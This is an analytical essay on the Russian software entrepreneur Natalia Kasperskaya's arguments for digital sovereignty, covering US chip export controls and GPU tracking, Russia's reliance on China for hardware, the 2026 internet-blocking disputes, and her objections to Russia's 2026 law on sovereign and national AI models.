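# Natalia Kasperskaya on artificial intelligence and Russian digital sovereignty

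## Natalia Kasperskaya and her case against technological dependence

Natalia Kasperskaya (also written Natalya Kaspersky; born 1966) is a Russian software entrepreneur and a prominent advocate of digital sovereignty for Russia. She co-founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, heads the data-security group InfoWatch, and chairs the board of Domestic Software (ARPP, from its Russian initials), an association of more than 300 Russian software companies. She argues that a country that depends on other countries' technology gives them power over it, and she has extended this view to artificial intelligence. But in July 2026, according to ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026), she criticized the Russian government's own bill on "sovereign" AI, arguing that sovereignty does not guarantee safety.

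Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and regulate its own digital systems without other states or foreign companies being able to stop it. Import substitution is the Russian policy of replacing foreign products, here software and hardware, with domestic ones. Russian scholars differ over how much sovereignty covers. Агафонов (2026), in *Угрозы российским ценностям в контексте цифрового суверенитета*, emphasizes a state's power to decide for itself how to regulate its digital space and the underlying infrastructure. Курочкин and Морозова (2024), in *Цифровая колониализация как угроза национальной безопасности*, distinguish a narrow sense, the right to control information flows on one's own territory, from a wide one that also covers technology and ideology.

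*Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (2022), an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), makes a more useful distinction between "technology sovereignty" and the "sovereign internet." Technology sovereignty is the ability to produce one's own digital technology without depending critically on others, while the sovereign internet is state control over what people inside the country publish and read online. A government can censor the internet thoroughly even if it relies on imported servers.

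### From antivirus to data leaks

Kasperskaya trained in applied mathematics and entered the software business in 1994 as a saleswoman. That year she took over distribution of an antivirus program that her first husband, Eugene Kaspersky, was developing with a small team. The group set up Kaspersky Lab in 1997. She ran the company for ten years, and its annual sales had passed $120 million by the end of that time. She lost the post after a falling-out with Kaspersky and cut her last ties to the firm in 2011.

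She came away with InfoWatch, which had been a sideline of Kaspersky Lab. InfoWatch sells data leak prevention software, which checks employees' emails and uploads for confidential material. The idea came from Igor Ashmanov, an entrepreneur in search and language technology whom she married in 2001. He suggested running a spam filter in reverse, so that it inspected what left a network instead of what entered it.

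### The argument

Kasperskaya made her general case to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 2018, at hearings on the law and funding of the digital economy. The Duma's speaker chaired the hearings, and a first deputy prime minister and the communications minister attended. According to the brief summary in InfoWatch's *N. Kaspersky Addresses State Duma on Digital Economy Development*, she warned of remote control and of the use of big data for geopolitical analysis, and asked the government to go slow in order to go fast, and so avoid "digital colonization".

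A lecture at ITMO University in St Petersburg supplies more of the reasoning. ITMO News' *New Technologies Pose New Threats* gives no date for it, but she treated bitcoin as the latest craze, which suggests the winter of 2017–18. Put together, the speech and the lecture come to something like this:

1. Every technological product has vulnerabilities, while its developers mention only the advantages.
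2. The maker of a device or service keeps control over it after the sale and can use that control from a distance.
3. Connected devices collect data on their users, and in bulk such data tells a foreign state a great deal about a whole country.
4. A state that adopts other people's technology in a hurry has no time to check it or to build its own, and so loses control. This is digital colonisation.
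5. A state should therefore slow down, assess the risks, and aim for technology that it commands itself.

She does not number her premises, and the one about haste has to be pieced together from her slogan.

Hardly anyone in computer security would dispute the claim about vulnerabilities. Her example was Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, which attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges through the industrial controllers that ran them. But Russian software has vulnerabilities too, so the claim gives no reason to prefer a domestic supplier. Stuxnet also fits her wider thesis rather loosely, because the controllers came from the German company Siemens, and most researchers attribute the attack to the United States and Israel rather than Germany.

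Kasperskaya's argument rests mainly on a claim about control. She told the students that people think they own their smartphones, when the phones belong to the companies that made them. A colleague of hers removed the manufacturer's restrictions from his phone, and within a couple of days the company had blocked it. Despite his skill, he could not undo the block. Her national example was March 2014, when Visa and MasterCard cut off customers of some Russian banks because of US sanctions. This is her best evidence, because the companies did not need a hidden back door to do it. They obeyed the law of the country they were based in. On this account, a foreign supplier differs from a Russian one more in which government it answers to than in the quality of its code.

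Her evidence on data is thinner. She pointed to torch apps that ask for access to contacts and the microphone, and to televisions that can hear everything in the room. Neither example shows that a state has read the contacts and movements of millions of foreigners, though one that did would surely learn something of military and political use. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which DGAP counts among the events that reinforced Russia's turn to digital sovereignty, would have been stronger evidence. She could also be quick to suspect foreign involvement. She told the same audience that a group of American cryptographers had created bitcoin, and the only support ITMO News records for this is "some features of the code".

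In the lecture she defined technological sovereignty as a state's ability to set its own technological agenda, in everything from data centres and phones to operating systems and bank payment software. She thought only the United States had it, because it needed no other country's research and development to keep its information systems running. China was moving towards it, with its own processors, search engines and messengers, and a payment system inside the WeChat app. Taken literally, her test rules out even the United States, whose leading chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Her examples better fit a looser test, in which sovereignty depends on who can cut off whom. Washington can put pressure on the Dutch and the Taiwanese, whereas Moscow could not put similar pressure on Visa. Under this test, a country can improve its position without making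 everything itself.

Курочкин and Морозова go further than Kasperskaya's slogan about colonisation by describing how it works. Drawing on another Russian analyst, they argue that countries unable to process big data see little value in it and trade it for offers of quick modernisation. Once these countries have adopted the supplier's standards, they are open to economic exploitation. Курочкин and Морозова also use a diagram of a favourable course for import substitution, taken from an article Kasperskaya published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in March 2018. They write that if new technologies were mostly Russian, the country could be 80–90% independent of Western digital colonialism by 2024, but they do not explain what the percentage measures. They reject the claim of the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, who said in November 2022 that Russia already had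 digital sovereignty because the foreign companies had left. They object that replacing those companies' products takes years of testing and development.

Kasperskaya has applied the same caution to AI. In InfoWatch's *New Data Security Solutions to Combat Cyber Threats*, an undated notice about a summit where she also met United Arab Emirates officials, she asks governments to assess the risks of any technology before adopting it, "especially when it comes to integrated and powerful AI systems". Her remark does not distinguish between foreign and domestic systems.

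Kasperskaya and her husband, Ashmanov, share some views but not all. According to bne IntelliNews' profile *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026), both have supported a "sovereign internet" separated from the global web, with access only to selected sites. Ashmanov, who has lectured on information warfare at Russian military academies, goes much further. The profile cites the journalist Maria Kolomychenko, who said on a podcast that he had used his subscribers' blog to call for bombing Ukrainian government buildings and attacking German arms factories and Western data centres. It does not attribute any such calls to Kasperskaya.

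### Her commercial interest

Kasperskaya's company, InfoWatch, sells the kind of technology she recommends. bne IntelliNews says it has over 600 employees and over 3,000 customers, many of them government agencies and public-sector companies, and describes it as dominant in the Russian market for leak prevention. In 2024 its revenue rose by more than half, to 3.9 billion roubles (about $53 million), and its net profit doubled. Kasperskaya has also helped shape policy. Domestic Software elected her to head a committee on information security tied to the state's digital economy programme, and InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'* lists unified standards for the Russian security industry among the committee's priorities. According to bne IntelliNews, she also helped save the industry's state privileges in the mid-2010s, after raising the matter with Vladimir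 Putin at a meeting, and more recently persuaded the government not to raise value added tax for software firms.

Import substitution has closed much of her market to foreign suppliers. Ляпичев (2024), in *Цифровая суверенизация средств защиты информации*, describes two presidential decrees of 2022. One bars certain buyers from purchasing foreign software for critical infrastructure without official approval. The other bans operators of such infrastructure from using security tools from "unfriendly" states, starting on 1 January 2025. InfoWatch's jump in revenue came in the last year before that deadline, when customers with foreign tools had to find replacements. The published figures do not show how much of the growth came from these customers, but some of it very likely did. The government's motives went well beyond the interests of software firms. DFRLab's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism*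 (2024) describes technological isolation as both a reality for Russia and a goal of its government.

None of this refutes her. Visa and MasterCard did cut off Russian cardholders in 2014, and somebody with no stake in selling software could defend the same premises. Her commercial interest does justify some suspicion of claims that rest on her word alone, such as the story of the colleague's phone. It also raises the question of where her argument would go against that interest. Her premises support knowing and controlling what a country depends on, but not buying from any particular Russian company. A country with a single dominant supplier of leak prevention software depends on that supplier, even if the supplier is Russian.

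Her principle also applies to Russian exports. She said at ITMO that every country should have technological sovereignty. By that standard, Western governments acted sensibly when they restricted Kaspersky Lab's products over its alleged ties to the Federal Security Service (FSB), even if the allegations were false, because the concern is whose orders a supplier might have to follow. Kasperskaya has not been involved in that company for years, but InfoWatch has a subsidiary in the Gulf, and a cautious ministry there could ask her the same about InfoWatch.

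### The quarrel over internet blocking in 2026

In the spring of 2026 she came into conflict with her own government. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?*, traces much heavier blocking to mid-2025, when oversight of the Russian internet passed from the FSB's technical departments to its Second Service, which deals with terrorism and political opponents. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reported that by mid-April 2026 the authorities had almost completely blocked the messaging platform Telegram and were acting against virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections people use to get round such blocks.

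On 3 April banking services failed for several hours, and customers could not pay by card or withdraw cash. Kasperskaya wrote that the cause was not an enemy attack but "our very own Roskomnadzor", the communications regulator, which she said had brought down half the services on the Russian internet in its frenzy against VPNs. She soon apologised for her "hasty conclusions". Meduza's *Kaspersky Lab co-founder says FSB unit overseeing internet blocking has ‘no idea’* (2026) reports that the regulator's head, Andrei Lipov, had told her the fault lay in the services of Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

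Despite her apology, Kasperskaya's first explanation still looks likelier than the one she accepted. Meduza's *Russia’s internet regulator blames Rostelecom network fault for widespread outages* (2026) reports that experts held Roskomnadzor responsible and that the agency demanded that news outlets delete reports saying so. It also states that Kasperskaya was forced to apologise, without naming who forced her. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed the VPN crackdown too, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) gives overloaded filtering systems as the reported cause. The disruption continued, and at the end of the month bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026) described collateral damage to banking, online shopping and healthcare. Durov had a grievance against the regulator, but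 Lipov also had every reason to blame a bank.

In May the business outlet The Bell reported that she had met officers of the Second Service and said afterwards that they had no idea how networks work. She denied that any meeting took place. According to Meduza, she said she had asked for a meeting but received no reply, while bne IntelliNews reported her saying that she had only discussed the possibility with colleagues.

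According to The Bell's sources, almost all of InfoWatch's developers work through a VPN, because many foreign development tools refuse connections from Russian addresses. Random blocking kept cutting the company off from updates and foreign code repositories. Roskomnadzor offered to put InfoWatch's VPN addresses on an allowlist, but Kasperskaya refused, fearing that exposing them would help the foreign side block the company too. If this is right, one of Russia's leading advocates of technological independence could not keep her own programmers working without foreign repositories eight years after her Duma speech. That bears out her diagnosis and shows how little import substitution had done for the tools Russians use to write software.

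The premises of her doctrine could cover harm of this sort, although the 2018 version describes a threat from abroad and treats the state as the party that needs protecting. Filtering equipment placed across a national network is a means of remote control, and the authorities tightened the filtering in a hurry. If her first post was correct, this left Russians with bank cards that did not work, the same outcome she had held against Visa. DGAP had warned in February 2022 that the Kremlin was damaging Russia's technological sovereignty by equating sovereignty with the security of the regime. Kolomychenko believes the state has since chosen complete ideological control and is ready to accept the consequences.

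Kasperskaya has not gone that far. She called herself a statist and a patriot, and was amused that people had cast her as a leader of "digital resistance". She wrote that such resistance is a natural response to "ill-considered digital pressure" and that she hoped it would never find leaders. In the posts that Meduza and bne IntelliNews quote, she complains that officials act clumsily and without explanation, but does not discuss the state's right to block.

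Her position on privacy is similar. In PLUSworld's undated *Natalia Kasperskaya stands for ‘digital code’*, she lists privacy violations by government authorities among the abuses of personal data, alongside fraud and blackmail. So she recognises that the state can do harm. She proposes a comprehensive "digital code", with the state protecting its citizens' privacy. Yet she has also said that personal data, including search histories, locations and private correspondence, should belong to the state. If an official misused a citizen's data, the citizen would then have to seek protection from the same state that owned the data.

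## Foreign chips, software and models in Russian AI

On 28 November 2026 the state news outlet Vesti published two short interviews in which Kasperskaya applied her argument about dependence to AI. In *Касперская об ограничениях ИИ в РФ* (2026) she lists the layers of an AI system. The first is processors, most of them made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. These go into computing cards (GPUs), where the American company Nvidia leads the world. The third layer is neural-network frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and train models, and the last is the model itself. She says that every card now reaching Russia is a grey import because US law forbids the sale, and that the West could deny Russia AI simply by limiting these supplies and, for example, starting to control each card.

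Her list needs one correction, because Nvidia designs the processors as well as the cards, and TSMC only manufactures them. The US government can therefore reach both layers through one American company.

### Who supplies each layer

Russian companies designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Those were general-purpose processors, and a Russian company that designed an AI chip today would find it even harder to get it made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a US rule that took effect on 19 November, explains that American regulators presume certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and restrict them unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to do so when the chip's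 designer lacks US approval.

Kasperskaya's claim about grey imports is close to true by definition, at least for Nvidia's AI cards, since US law bars their sale to Russia. It is much harder to say how many arrive. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that smugglers divert AI chips to unauthorised countries, but it puts no figure on the trade, and the country it names is China. Russian supply falls short of demand. In November 2026, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* described a real "microchip famine" among Russian buyers, and Vesti mentions a forecast that the Russian AI market will need 70,000 cards by 2030.

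CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a working group under a government subcommission proposed allowing foreign GPUs in the trusted systems that run critical infrastructure and state databases, because there are no domestic ones. RB.RU's *Российским разработчикам могут разрешить использовать иностранные чипы для ИИ* (2026) adds that the permission would be temporary and apply only where official registers list no suitable Russian equivalent. The digital ministry responded that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that cybersecurity requirements would still apply.

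On the same day, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Правительство определило критерии для ИИ-дата-центров* (2026) reported draft criteria for "AI data centres", which officials want to give cheaper electricity and tax breaks. Only Russian public authorities, or organisations that Russia and its citizens control, could apply. If both drafts were adopted, the state could subsidise Russian-owned data centres filled with foreign chips.

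A foreign government has less control over frameworks. Pantserev (2026), in *AI-technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty*, names Google's TensorFlow as the main one. That is out of date, since most developers of large models now use PyTorch, which also came from an American company, Meta. Both are open source, so anyone who has downloaded the code can keep, copy and change it. The US government could obstruct updates and access to the sites where programmers share fixes. The damage would be gradual, like the damage InfoWatch has already had from its trouble reaching foreign repositories.

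CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards, locks users in more. The frameworks rely on it when they run on Nvidia hardware, and a laboratory that gives up the cards has to give up CUDA too. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes the Chinese equivalents as buggy, badly documented and unstable. It predicts that even Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

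Russia is stronger in models than in chips or software. Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT both date from 2023. Pantserev puts Russian developers about a year behind Western ones, but he bases this on launch dates, which are weak evidence of how the models compare in 2026. He also describes a cheaper approach, in which researchers at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan took Meta's openly available Llama model and trained it further on 150 billion tokens (word fragments) of Kazakh, Russian and Turkish text. No government can recall a model file already stored on a server in Astana, but Meta could decide not to publish its next model.

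The US government has less legal control over AI models than it once planned. A January 2025 rule would have created an export category for some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally abolished that category.

### Could the West control every card?

According to Vesti's headline, Kasperskaya said that the United States can control every GPU card, but her own words are vaguer. "Controlling each card" might mean checking where it goes when it is sold, or interfering with it once it is running in Moscow. Her older story about the phone that its maker blocked remotely suggests she would not rule out interference. The claim's accuracy depends on whether she means cutting off new supply, tracking or disabling cards already installed, or closing foreign online services.

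The United States has been trying to cut off supply for years, and the grey imports she describes are evidence that chips still get through. Officials fear that traders in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand pass chips on, so the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The fear is mainly about China, and cards for Russia may well travel by other routes. Still, every closed route makes further cards more expensive and slower to arrive. A tighter ban would not affect the cards Russia already has, which can keep working for years.

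Tracking is less advanced than her remark might suggest. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, declarations by companies and "ping-based" signals, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Moscow.

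The chip industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". A congressman who supports the bill says people at Nvidia told him privately that they could certainly meet them. They put nothing in writing, but their view is easier to believe than the association's because they would have to build the tracking technology and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

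The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism, and it covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, complains that the deadlines are too long and that inspections can be announced in advance. The bill is unlikely to affect cards already in use in Russia.

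Nvidia is also introducing its own checks. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company will require non-US "neoclouds", specialised firms that rent out AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of their Nvidia products for US government audits. A smuggler's customer in Russia would be unlikely to sign up, but the tool could act as a check on supply by identifying neoclouds whose cards had gone missing.

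CSET concludes that location checks are feasible at a real but bearable cost, and that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also thinks the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and would supplement them with physical inspections. If an owner takes a card offline, inspectors can investigate why it stopped responding.

None of these measures switches a card off, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch. Kasperskaya would presumably reply that manufacturers always say so, and an outsider cannot easily prove her wrong. But her phone example doesn't apply well to cards, because a phone is useless without a network, while an operator can run cards in a closed data centre that outside commands can't reach.

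Foreign states and companies have used their power most fully over online services. *The Kremlin*, a 2026 article from the Indian think tank Gateway House, recounts how Western cloud providers withdrew and ChatGPT became inaccessible after the invasion, and how Russian companies then built replacements. The ChatGPT part cannot be quite right, because OpenAI released it only in November 2022, months after the invasion. But the article's main point, that losing foreign services did not end Russian AI, still holds.

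The remaining way around the export limits is to rent foreign chips in a third country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the November rule is meant to stop remote computing from undermining the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of calculating speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the company's published specifications, or roughly 1% of the 70,000 cards in the Russian forecast. This rule alone would not stop a start-up from training a modest model below the threshold, but Russia could not move its AI industry abroad.

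Kasperskaya's claim is too strong if it means that the West could stop Russian AI. The West can delay it, reduce its scale and make it more expensive. Even under a total embargo, Russia would keep its installed cards, downloaded frameworks and domestic models, but they would age while competitors bought new hardware every year. Falling behind in this way is enough to support her argument, and it is already happening without anyone controlling each card.

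### China as the remaining supplier

In the other interview, Vesti's *Касперская о процессорах в России* (2026), Kasperskaya said that Russia has its own processors "down to 90 nanometres", and that they suit military uses but not AI. The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology that leading factories reached around 2004, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. Nvidia's H100 has roughly 90 times as many transistors per square millimetre as an Intel processor of that time. Missiles and radars can often use small quantities of old, sturdy chips, but training a large model takes thousands of the densest chips available.

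To catch up, Russia would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Kasperskaya said a single Dutch company makes them. That company, ASML, is the only one that sells the most advanced type, but Japanese firms make older ones. She thinks the Americans and the Chinese have the potential to build their own machines, but she sees no such potential in Russia. She concluded that Russia can look only to China for hardware.

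This is a striking statement from a campaigner for import substitution, and she deserves some credit for making it on a state news site. But Chinese cards might not end Russia's dependence, because her premises that makers keep control of their products and that states gather data through them apply to Huawei as much as to Nvidia. DFRLab found in 2024 that Russian companies were better at replacing foreign software than foreign hardware, and that the country was becoming more digitally dependent on China.

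China is also short of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, covers a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for the equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It expects the computing power to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

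If each card in the Russian forecast were as good as an H100, this one campus could hold all the cards Russia needs up to 2030, with room to spare. This suggests that China could supply Russia if it chose to. But Chinese companies want the same chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, and that China's shortage will get worse. The article argues for keeping US export controls, so one might discount it a little.

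But separate work by Epoch AI reaches a similar result. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that lead to fall to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the 2028 figures for memory and computing power per gigabyte puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. A Russian buyer would have to wait behind many others for Huawei's chips, and Huawei's own access to memory depends partly on how well the United States enforces its export rules.

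Buying from China mostly changes which country Russia depends on. This still helps Moscow, because Beijing has little wish to enforce American sanctions and a country with two suppliers is harder to pressure than one with a single supplier. The test that best fits Kasperskaya's own examples, however, is who can cut off whom. Russia has some leverage as a seller of oil and gas, but it makes no AI hardware that China would miss.

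### The AI she would have Russia build

Kasperskaya is more positive about applications. She told Vesti that Russia has good work in image recognition, where she called the company VisionLabs one of the world's leaders, and in narrow fields such as industrial AI. *Meeting with the president of the group of companies InfoWatch* (Novosibirsk State University, 2025) reports that when she spoke at the university in August 2025, she recommended using AI to control driverless vehicles, analyse medical tests and take over other routine tasks in which it advises people instead of making decisions. Driverless vehicles don't fit that description well, since they have to brake without waiting for a person's approval.

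Russia already has AI products in these fields. Gateway House describes MosMedAI, a state radiology platform with 17 AI services that reaches 2,000 hospitals in 74 regions, and Cognitive Pilot, a company part-owned by Sberbank that makes AI-driven farm machinery and urban transport. It also claims that Russia has a sovereign AI stack "from chips to foundation models". The chip it names, ALTAI, is neuromorphic, meaning its circuits imitate nerve cells. Such chips can do recognition tasks on little power, but they are not used to train large language models such as GigaChat.

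In Novosibirsk, Kasperskaya justified these priorities by saying that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were greatly overrated. She did not present the priorities as a response to the chip shortage, but some of them would suit a country with few graphics cards. AlexNet, the program that set off the boom in image recognition in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards. Driverless vehicles would suit such a country less well, since developers train them on large amounts of video and every vehicle needs a capable chip on board.

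Kasperskaya forecast in Novosibirsk that large language models would soon enter a stage of decline and "certain disappointment". They have instead become far more capable since she spoke, above all at writing software and working through long tasks with little help. Demand has also grown, and CFR describes China's need for AI computing as rising exponentially as the models improve.

Disappointment is harder to measure, and many companies have surely had some. But Russian buyers would not be searching China for accelerators if they were losing interest. Kasperskaya's warning in November 2026 that the West could deny Russia AI is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. She may have had image recognition and factories in mind, but most of the scarce cards are for large language models. If these models were in decline, an embargo on the cards would be a much smaller threat.

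## The dispute over sovereign and trusted AI in Russia's 2026 law

Kasperskaya forecast disappointment with large language models and also tried to restrict their use by law. She joined a working group that Vladimir Kozhin, a member of the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), set up in 2025 to draft a bill against risky uses of generative AI. According to ComNews, citing her Telegram channel, Putin saw the bill on 9 December 2025 and supported it, and the digital ministry then spent six months rewriting it.

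A much wider draft came out on 18 March 2026. According to the law firm BGP Litigation, it covered the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI. It is unclear how much of the working group's text survived in it, but one central idea did. www1.ru (2026), summarising a report in the newspaper Kommersant, describes a May version in which a model counted as "trusted" only once it was in a special register. That version also had categories for "sovereign" and "national" models, whose developers needed approval from the FSB and from FSTEC, the service that certifies information security products, before training them on state data.

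The June text was shorter and milder. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported that the bill had shrunk from 21 articles to 13 and had a new title about supporting AI instead of regulating it. The May version had covered both sovereign models, defined by who made them, and trusted models, defined by whether the state trusted them. In June the ministry dropped the trusted category. Kasperskaya complained that the ministry had replaced "trusted" with "sovereign", and SecurityLab describes the change in the same way, although "sovereign" was already in the May version.

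The new text reached the State Duma in the last week of June, without public hearings. Deputies passed the first reading on 7 July, according to Vesti, and the second and third on 8 July, according to the Duma's notice. (Rossiyskaya Gazeta misprinted the latter date as "8 June".) The radio station Business FM reported Kasperskaya's complaint that a week from introduction to adoption was unprecedented for the IT industry. Her own earlier post implies that it took at least ten days, which is still very fast for the law that puts a basic definition of AI into Russian legislation.

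The upper house approved the law on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that Putin then signed it and that the official portal for legal acts published it on 26 July.

### What the law requires

Reports disagree about when the law takes effect. Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) gives September 2026 for the principal provisions, while parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, gives 1 March 2027 for the main part. A law firm's reading of the adopted text, Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), explains the difference. The law as a whole took effect on 1 September 2026, but the provisions on sovereign and national models, on developers and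 on labelling do not take effect until 1 March 2027. The two categories at the centre of the dispute were therefore not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

The law covers "large foundation models", which are programs that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level, have at least a billion parameters, handle many kinds of task, and serve as a basis for other software. Size is an odd criterion if the concern is harm. Linux.org.ru, a Russian programmers' forum, points out that the Chinese model Qwen2-0.5B falls outside the law because it has only half a billion parameters. Most systems that recognise faces or score loan applications would also fall outside it, although they can do a person more damage than a chatbot can.

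Sovereign and national models share three requirements, which Pepeliaev Group sets out:

- The developer is a Russian legal entity in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship controls more than half the votes.
- The model answers requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
- The model has passed a check that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government sets.

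For a **sovereign** model, the developer must also do the work itself at every stage of the model's life and be able to reproduce the entire development process, including training. For a **national** model, a Russian developer must determine and modify the essential characteristics, such as structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government will draw up the exact list of these characteristics. The components can be foreign but must have an open licence. Under Linux.org.ru's interpretation, they can include even the original model the developer starts from.

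Rossiyskaya Gazeta sums up the difference by saying that sovereign models can use only domestic components. Taken literally, this would exclude every Russian model, since companies told the government that all Russian AI products use foreign components. The criteria Pepeliaev Group lists cover who does the work and whether they could repeat it, but not who made the chips.

Only sovereign and national models qualify for state support, access to state data and an exemption that lets developers train on copyrighted works. The government can also reserve "sensitive" areas for them, and Interfax gives government information systems as an example. Foreign models remain legal elsewhere. CNews reported in June that the authorities had dropped the idea of banning them and would not require Russian models in every information system. Foreign models already used in the sensitive areas can stay until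 2032 if all their data remains in Russia.

### Kasperskaya's alternative and her objections

According to ComNews, Kasperskaya listed the features that set the working group's bill apart. The bill left AI development unregulated so that Russia would not fall behind. It restricted the use of AI in fields that directly affect people's lives, including education, public administration and lawmaking. It also introduced trusted AI, which FSTEC, the FSB and a research consortium on AI security would check. The consortium includes the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Academy of Cryptography and more than a dozen companies that develop AI.

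So she had already accepted the usual argument against regulation, that it holds the technology back. She and the ministry both want developers to be free to work as they choose, but they disagree about what should happen when someone uses a model in a school or a ministry.

Kasperskaya complained that the ministry's bill set no limits on the use of AI, so people could use it in place of textbooks or have it write laws. Lawyers' summaries of the adopted text support her complaint. The power to reserve a field limits which models officials can use but not what they use them for, so a ministry could have GigaChat draft a statute without breaking the rules. But she overstated her case when she told Business FM that the law merely prescribes the use of AI, because the government had just dropped the idea of forcing it on everyone.

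Limits may still come in another law. Firm.One, a law firm that analysed the text in July, notes that officials are still working on bills, such as the March draft, about the safe use of AI and the fields where people can apply it. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year.

Her second objection was that "sovereign" is essentially a geographical label for a model made in Russia. But the definition concerns ownership and control more than geography. The reproducibility requirement also has some value for safety. If an inspector suspects that someone has planted harmful examples in the training data, the developer can remove them and train the model again. Nobody in Russia can do that with a downloaded model whose makers have not released the training data.

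The law obliges developers of sovereign and national models to take safety measures, set operating rules and keep documentation detailed enough for someone to assess whether the model is safe. But neither law firm mentions an outside body that has to make this assessment. The only compulsory outside check they describe covers legality and values, so a model could pass it and still leak its users' data to anyone who phrased a request cleverly. Kasperskaya is right about the law itself, though by-laws may fill the gap and existing security rules for state systems still apply.

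The objection also fixes a weakness in her older argument, because she now applies her point about vulnerabilities to Russian suppliers too. Although a testing regime would probably bring work to security firms like hers, the gap is still real.

### The government's case

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, argued in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Russia needed a legal framework to support its own AI and to protect citizens from threats such as deepfakes. He told Interfax that the aim was to encourage the use of Russian AI "in critically important fields". Volodin left the details to by-laws to avoid losing time.

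The law's provisions on deepfakes are weak. People who make audio or video with a large model may label it but do not have to, and websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must make labelling possible. A fraudster who fakes a relative's voice will not add a label. Grigorenko himself said that measures against such fraud were still being prepared.

The case for support over prohibition is better, and it comes mainly from business. According to SecurityLab, the oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries and Russ opposed the earlier draft, along with industry associations. They warned that it would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. These are lobbyists' figures and may well be too high, but cutting firms off from foreign components would probably still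 cost them a great deal.

However, the companies were attacking the rules on origin, which required sovereign and national models to be trained only on Russian data and created only by Russian citizens. The ministry could have dropped these rules and kept the security checks. That would have been close to what Kasperskaya wanted, so she had no need to defend the rules that upset Rosneft.

The ministry had other reasons to cut the text down. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the presidential council on civil legislation had also criticised the earlier draft. Pepeliaev Group notes that the detailed division of liability between developers, owners and users was dropped along with trusted models. Officials in a hurry may have removed everything likely to cause an argument. The ministry did not answer ComNews's questions.

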